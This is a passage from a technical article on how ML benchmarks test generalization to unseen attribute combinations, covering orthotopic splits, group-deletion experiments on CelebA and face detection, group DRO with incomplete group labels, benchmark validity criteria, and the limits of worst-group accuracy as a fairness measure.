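Since s can't exceed 100%, this gives a lower limit for u. For uLA, the method with self-supervised pretraining, the limit is 39% with two colours per shape, 61% with three, 73% with four and 88% with five. With two colours, ERM scored 31.9%, slightly less than the 33.3% share of familiar pairings. If ERM classified nearly all of those correctly, it got nearly all the new ones wrong, which is worse than guessing among six shapes. This makes sense if the classifier uses colour to rule out shapes, because when no blue object in training is a cube, blue is evidence against "cube".

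Tsirigotis and colleagues write that LC, like ERM and group DRO, can't score above the share of familiar pairings. But in their table, LC scored 94.6% with five colours (C = 5), above the 83.3% share, so it got at least 68% of the new pairings right. With four colours it stayed below the share, so a method that works with one gap per shape can fail with two. Good results from single-group deletion may therefore not carry over to data with many gaps.

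At C = 2, some failures may be unavoidable, because about 36% of the possible selections split the grid of shapes and colours into unlinked parts, which leaves some pairings impossible to infer. Such splits occur in fewer than one in a thousand selections at C = 3 and never at C = 4 or 5. The building dataset in *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* gives each roof type a single use, which is the extreme case, equivalent to C = 1.

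### Orthotopic splits

Camposampiero and colleagues designed a test for data with more than two annotated properties, in which the model has to name all of them. They call it orthotopic evaluation, after the orthotope, a box in any number of dimensions. Suppose there are I properties. The experimenter reserves some values of each, chooses a number c from 0 to I, and then does the following:

1. List every set of c + 1 properties.
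2. For each set, remove from training every example that has reserved values for all the properties in the set.
3. Test on the removed examples.

In their worked example, each image has three numbered properties, and the set under consideration is the first two. The reserved values are 2 and above for the first property and 1 and above for the second. Of the images (0,3,2), (2,4,0), (3,4,2), (1,1,1) and (1,3,2), this step removes (2,4,0) and (3,4,2), because only those have reserved values for both properties.

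After all the steps, the training set contains exactly those examples with at most c reserved values. The test example least like the training data shares c values with its nearest training example, so Camposampiero and colleagues call c the compositional similarity index. Take shape, size and colour, with "cube", "small" and "blue" reserved:

| c | Training includes | Test includes |
|---|---|---|
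| 0 | No cubes, nothing small, nothing blue | Anything with a reserved value |
| 1 | Large red cubes, but no small cubes or blue cubes | Anything with two or three reserved values |
| 2 | Small red cubes and large blue cubes | Small blue cubes |

At c = 2, a model that treats "small cube" as a single concept can still recognize a small blue cube. At c = 1, training contains no small cubes, so a model must have learned size and shape separately to recognize one. At c = I, no combinations are withheld, so the test uses ones the model has seen in training.

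Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and counted an image as correct only if the model predicted every property correctly. Nearly all models were perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalized at c = 0. Above c = 0, accuracy usually rose with c. On two datasets of simple drawn or rendered shapes, most models scored close to 100% when c was 2 or more but did poorly at c = 1.

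The benchmark's design partly causes the failure at c = 0, because every test image has a value that was never a correct answer in training, and the model scores only if it names that value. At c = 1 and above, every test combination lies in the discrete affine hull, because it can be reached by starting from an example without reserved values and adding the changes one property at a time. If energies are additive, the low scores at c = 1 are not due to missing information.

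The researchers attribute the effect of c entirely to the similarity between training and test data, since about 60% of the data goes to training in each case. But to keep the training share constant with three properties and equal reserved shares, the experimenter must reserve about 43% of each property's values at c = 1 and about 74% at c = 2. The test sets therefore also differ in the values they cover.

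Mahajan and colleagues' five-attribute version of CelebA is mild by this standard. When they delete one of the 32 groups, some training groups still share four of the deleted group's five attribute values, so c = 4. CRM's large lead there doesn't show how well it would do at c = 1.

Orthotopic evaluation needs one training run per model, while single-group deletion needs one per group. However, orthotopic evaluation removes about 40% of the data at once. Comparing network designs is also useful, since the CelebA and Waterbirds comparisons hold the design fixed. On I-RAVEN, a dataset of simple black-and-white shapes, a standard ResNet-18 got 11.3% of the unseen combinations right. Giving each property its own network raised this to 76.1%. Separating only the first layer by property raised it to 66.2%, with at most 16% more parameters.

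### Removing a whole demographic group

Removing every man from CelebA's training set, rather than only the blond men, would make "male" an attribute value that is new at test time. Every training image would then show a woman, so gender couldn't predict hair colour in training. A high score would show that recognizing hair colour transfers from women to men, but not that the classifier can recombine hair colour and gender.

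Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, ran this kind of test on face detection, the task of locating faces in a photograph. One person annotated 16,256 images with the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face. The researchers then trained the detector YOLOv5 with one group left out, keeping the training set size and the test set the same each time. The table shows recall, the share of a group's faces that the detector found.

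| Missing from training | Asian faces | Black faces | Indian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Removing a group from training usually had little effect, even on that group. Recall for Asian faces was highest when there were none in training. The exception was Black faces, for which recall was two to three points lower when they were left out than when another group was. They were also the hardest to detect when training included every group. Moussi and colleagues didn't try leaving out White faces, which make up about 71% of the dataset, so these results cover only the smaller groups.

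Removing either sex from training lowered recall for that sex. With both in training, the detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's. Recall for women fell to 74.5% without women in training, and recall for men fell to 71.1% without men. These are means of three runs, reported without standard errors, so part of each difference may be noise. Removing a sex probably also changes which scenes are in the training set, because a photograph of a man and a woman together can't stay in a set without men.

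The effects may be small partly because every example has the same label, "face". Ethnicity can't predict a label that never varies, so removing a group creates no shortcut. Removing the blond men from CelebA does create one, because every remaining man then has the same label. The face-detection results therefore aren't evidence that missing combinations are harmless.

### Groups that nobody has annotated

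A group can also be present in the data but unlabeled. Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Data*, interviewed 24 people with machine-learning experience at a large technology company. Nearly all said it was difficult to know in advance which characteristics of the data matter. One asked, "how do we know who and what is missing?"

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, studied group DRO with an incomplete list of groups. They prove that there is always at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either ERM's solution is already optimal for the shortened list or some optimal solution for that list does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

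The case of two groups shows why. ERM minimizes π₁R₁ + π₂R₂, where π is a group's share of the population and R is its average loss. If the list contains only group 2 and group DRO lowers R₂ below its value under ERM, then R₁ must be higher than under ERM, because otherwise the weighted sum would be below its minimum. The theorem doesn't imply that every omission does harm.

A partial list still helped in their experiments. They gave the methods the annotations for one CivilComments identity at a time and measured worst-group accuracy over all identities. Group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on which identity's annotations it received, compared with 48.0% for ERM.

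Their own method, MARLA, needs no group labels for training. It starts from an ERM model and gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label the model gives a low probability. It then finds the few directions in feature space along which these examples vary most, and corrects the classifier's scores only along those directions. With no group information at all, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% on CelebA, compared with 57.6% for ERM.

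But this works only if the held-out data includes examples the model gets wrong. If that data has no blond men, there are no errors on blond men to correct. Good results when groups are present but unannotated are therefore not evidence that a method can cope with a deleted group.

### Three criteria for a benchmark

A design can be sensible and still produce a benchmark that compares methods poorly. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that popular benchmarks disagree about which methods are best. The best method on Waterbirds, for instance, was the second worst on NICO++. They propose three criteria for a useful benchmark:

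1. Ordinary training must fail, meaning that ERM's accuracy differs between groups.
2. Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
3. Benchmarks of similar difficulty must agree about the methods.

They measure the first by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, and the second by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. For the third, they need a measure of how far the spurious correlation makes the task difficult:

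K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)].

Both probabilities are for the worst test group, and the reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. K is high if reweighting helps the worst test group a lot. Bell and colleagues then calculate how quickly the agreement between two benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows. A higher figure in the last column means that a benchmark agrees more with benchmarks that have a similar K.

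| Dataset | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

MultiNLI meets the first two criteria but fails the third. Bell and colleagues don't blame the dataset for this, as its makers never intended it as a test of spurious correlations.

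The evidence for this failure is weaker than the table suggests. K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing values from BERT with values from ResNet. CivilComments is the only other text dataset in their study, so nearly all the comparisons behind MultiNLI's score are between BERT and ResNet values. They also set no threshold for passing, yet MetaShift passes the second criterion with a spread of 3.0, while ImageNetBG, a dataset with altered image backgrounds, fails it with 2.2.

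Bell and colleagues tested the datasets with no group deleted. The first two criteria can also be applied to the versions with a group deleted, using Mahajan and colleagues' results. Those results don't include accuracy for each group, so the first column below uses the gap between ERM's average and worst-group accuracy instead. The other columns give the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across ERM, group DRO, LC, sLA and CRM. All figures for the versions with a group deleted use means over the scenarios.

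| Dataset | ERM's gap, with deletion | Spread across methods, nothing deleted | Spread across methods, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 34.9 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| CelebA | 46.8 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| MetaShift | 25.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| MultiNLI | 60.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| CivilComments | 24.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| NICO++ | 49.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

ERM fails on all six datasets, but not in every scenario. For example, it scored 86.7% on CelebA without non-blond men. Deletion makes the biggest difference on MultiNLI, where the spread across methods triples. NICO++ does badly on the second criterion because it can hardly separate these methods. Its spread of 2.7 points is smaller than the standard error of CRM's score alone (4.3 points). ERM's large gap on NICO++ may also have little to do with spurious correlations, since Bell and colleagues found a K of −0.47 there, meaning that reweighting hurt the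 worst group.

Testing the third criterion would require a new version of K, because reweighting can't give more weight to a group with no examples. Still, it is encouraging that, across all eight methods, mean worst-group accuracies on any two of the five datasets with several scenarios have a correlation of at least 0.63. The highest, 0.96, is between MultiNLI and CivilComments. This check is rough, because there are only eight methods and three of them make related corrections for group frequency, but MultiNLI looks more useful with a group deleted than with all its groups.

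Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In eight trials, this changed worst-group accuracy by between −3.6 and +2.2 points compared with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Someone who knows which combination is missing from their data can instead look for a scenario whose missing group has a similar size and belongs to a similarly common class.

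### What a good score implies about fairness

Minimax fairness evaluates a classifier by its performance on the group for which it works worst. If performance is measured by error rate, the fairest classifier is the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is one way to train for this.

A high worst-group accuracy shows that, on this test set, the classifier was right at least that often for every listed group. In a deletion benchmark, it also shows that the training method achieved this without examples of one group. It doesn't show that a product will be as accurate for every group, because the product's training data will have different gaps and its users will differ from the people in the test set.

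A high worst-group score doesn't mean that groups are treated equally, and greater equality doesn't mean that anyone is better off. When Moussi and colleagues removed women from training, the standard deviation of recall between the sexes fell from 0.015 to 0.007, so the detector became fairer by that measure. But the gap narrowed because the detector found fewer women. Recall for men, the lower of the two, only rose from 73.0% to 73.1%, so almost nothing changed by the minimax standard.

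The claim also covers only the groups on the list. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested gender classifiers on groups that combine demographic attributes with conditions such as lighting, image quality and facial accessories. Accuracy on the worst of these groups was up to 26.43 points below overall accuracy. So a classifier can do well on "men" as a whole and badly on older men in poor light. Finer groups don't fully solve the problem, because estimates for the smallest ones are unreliable and Aslam and colleagues have to exclude them.

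The labels also limit what we can conclude from a score. CelebA's gender attribute has two values, assigned by an external annotator. Bell and colleagues argue that pairing it with hair colour reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking. At the least, a score for "blond men" describes photographs that someone labelled as blond and male, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier works for people who don't fit either gender value.

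WIDER-FAIR's annotator could mark a face as undetermined or as outside the four ethnic categories, and the researchers dropped every image containing such a face. This avoids forced guesses, but the test then leaves out the people whose appearance is hardest to categorize. The researchers checked the labels by testing whether similar faces had similar labels. This check can show that the annotator was consistent, but not that the people in the photographs would describe themselves the same way.

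Researchers who only want to compare methods can avoid these problems by using a dataset without people. Waterbirds scored higher than CelebA on agreement with similar benchmarks, as did Citybirds, a version Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. Claims about a demographic group still require test data from that group, ideally with labels its members chose themselves. Training data from the group is also worth collecting. With blond men in the training set, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on CelebA, three percentage points higher than CRM reached without them.
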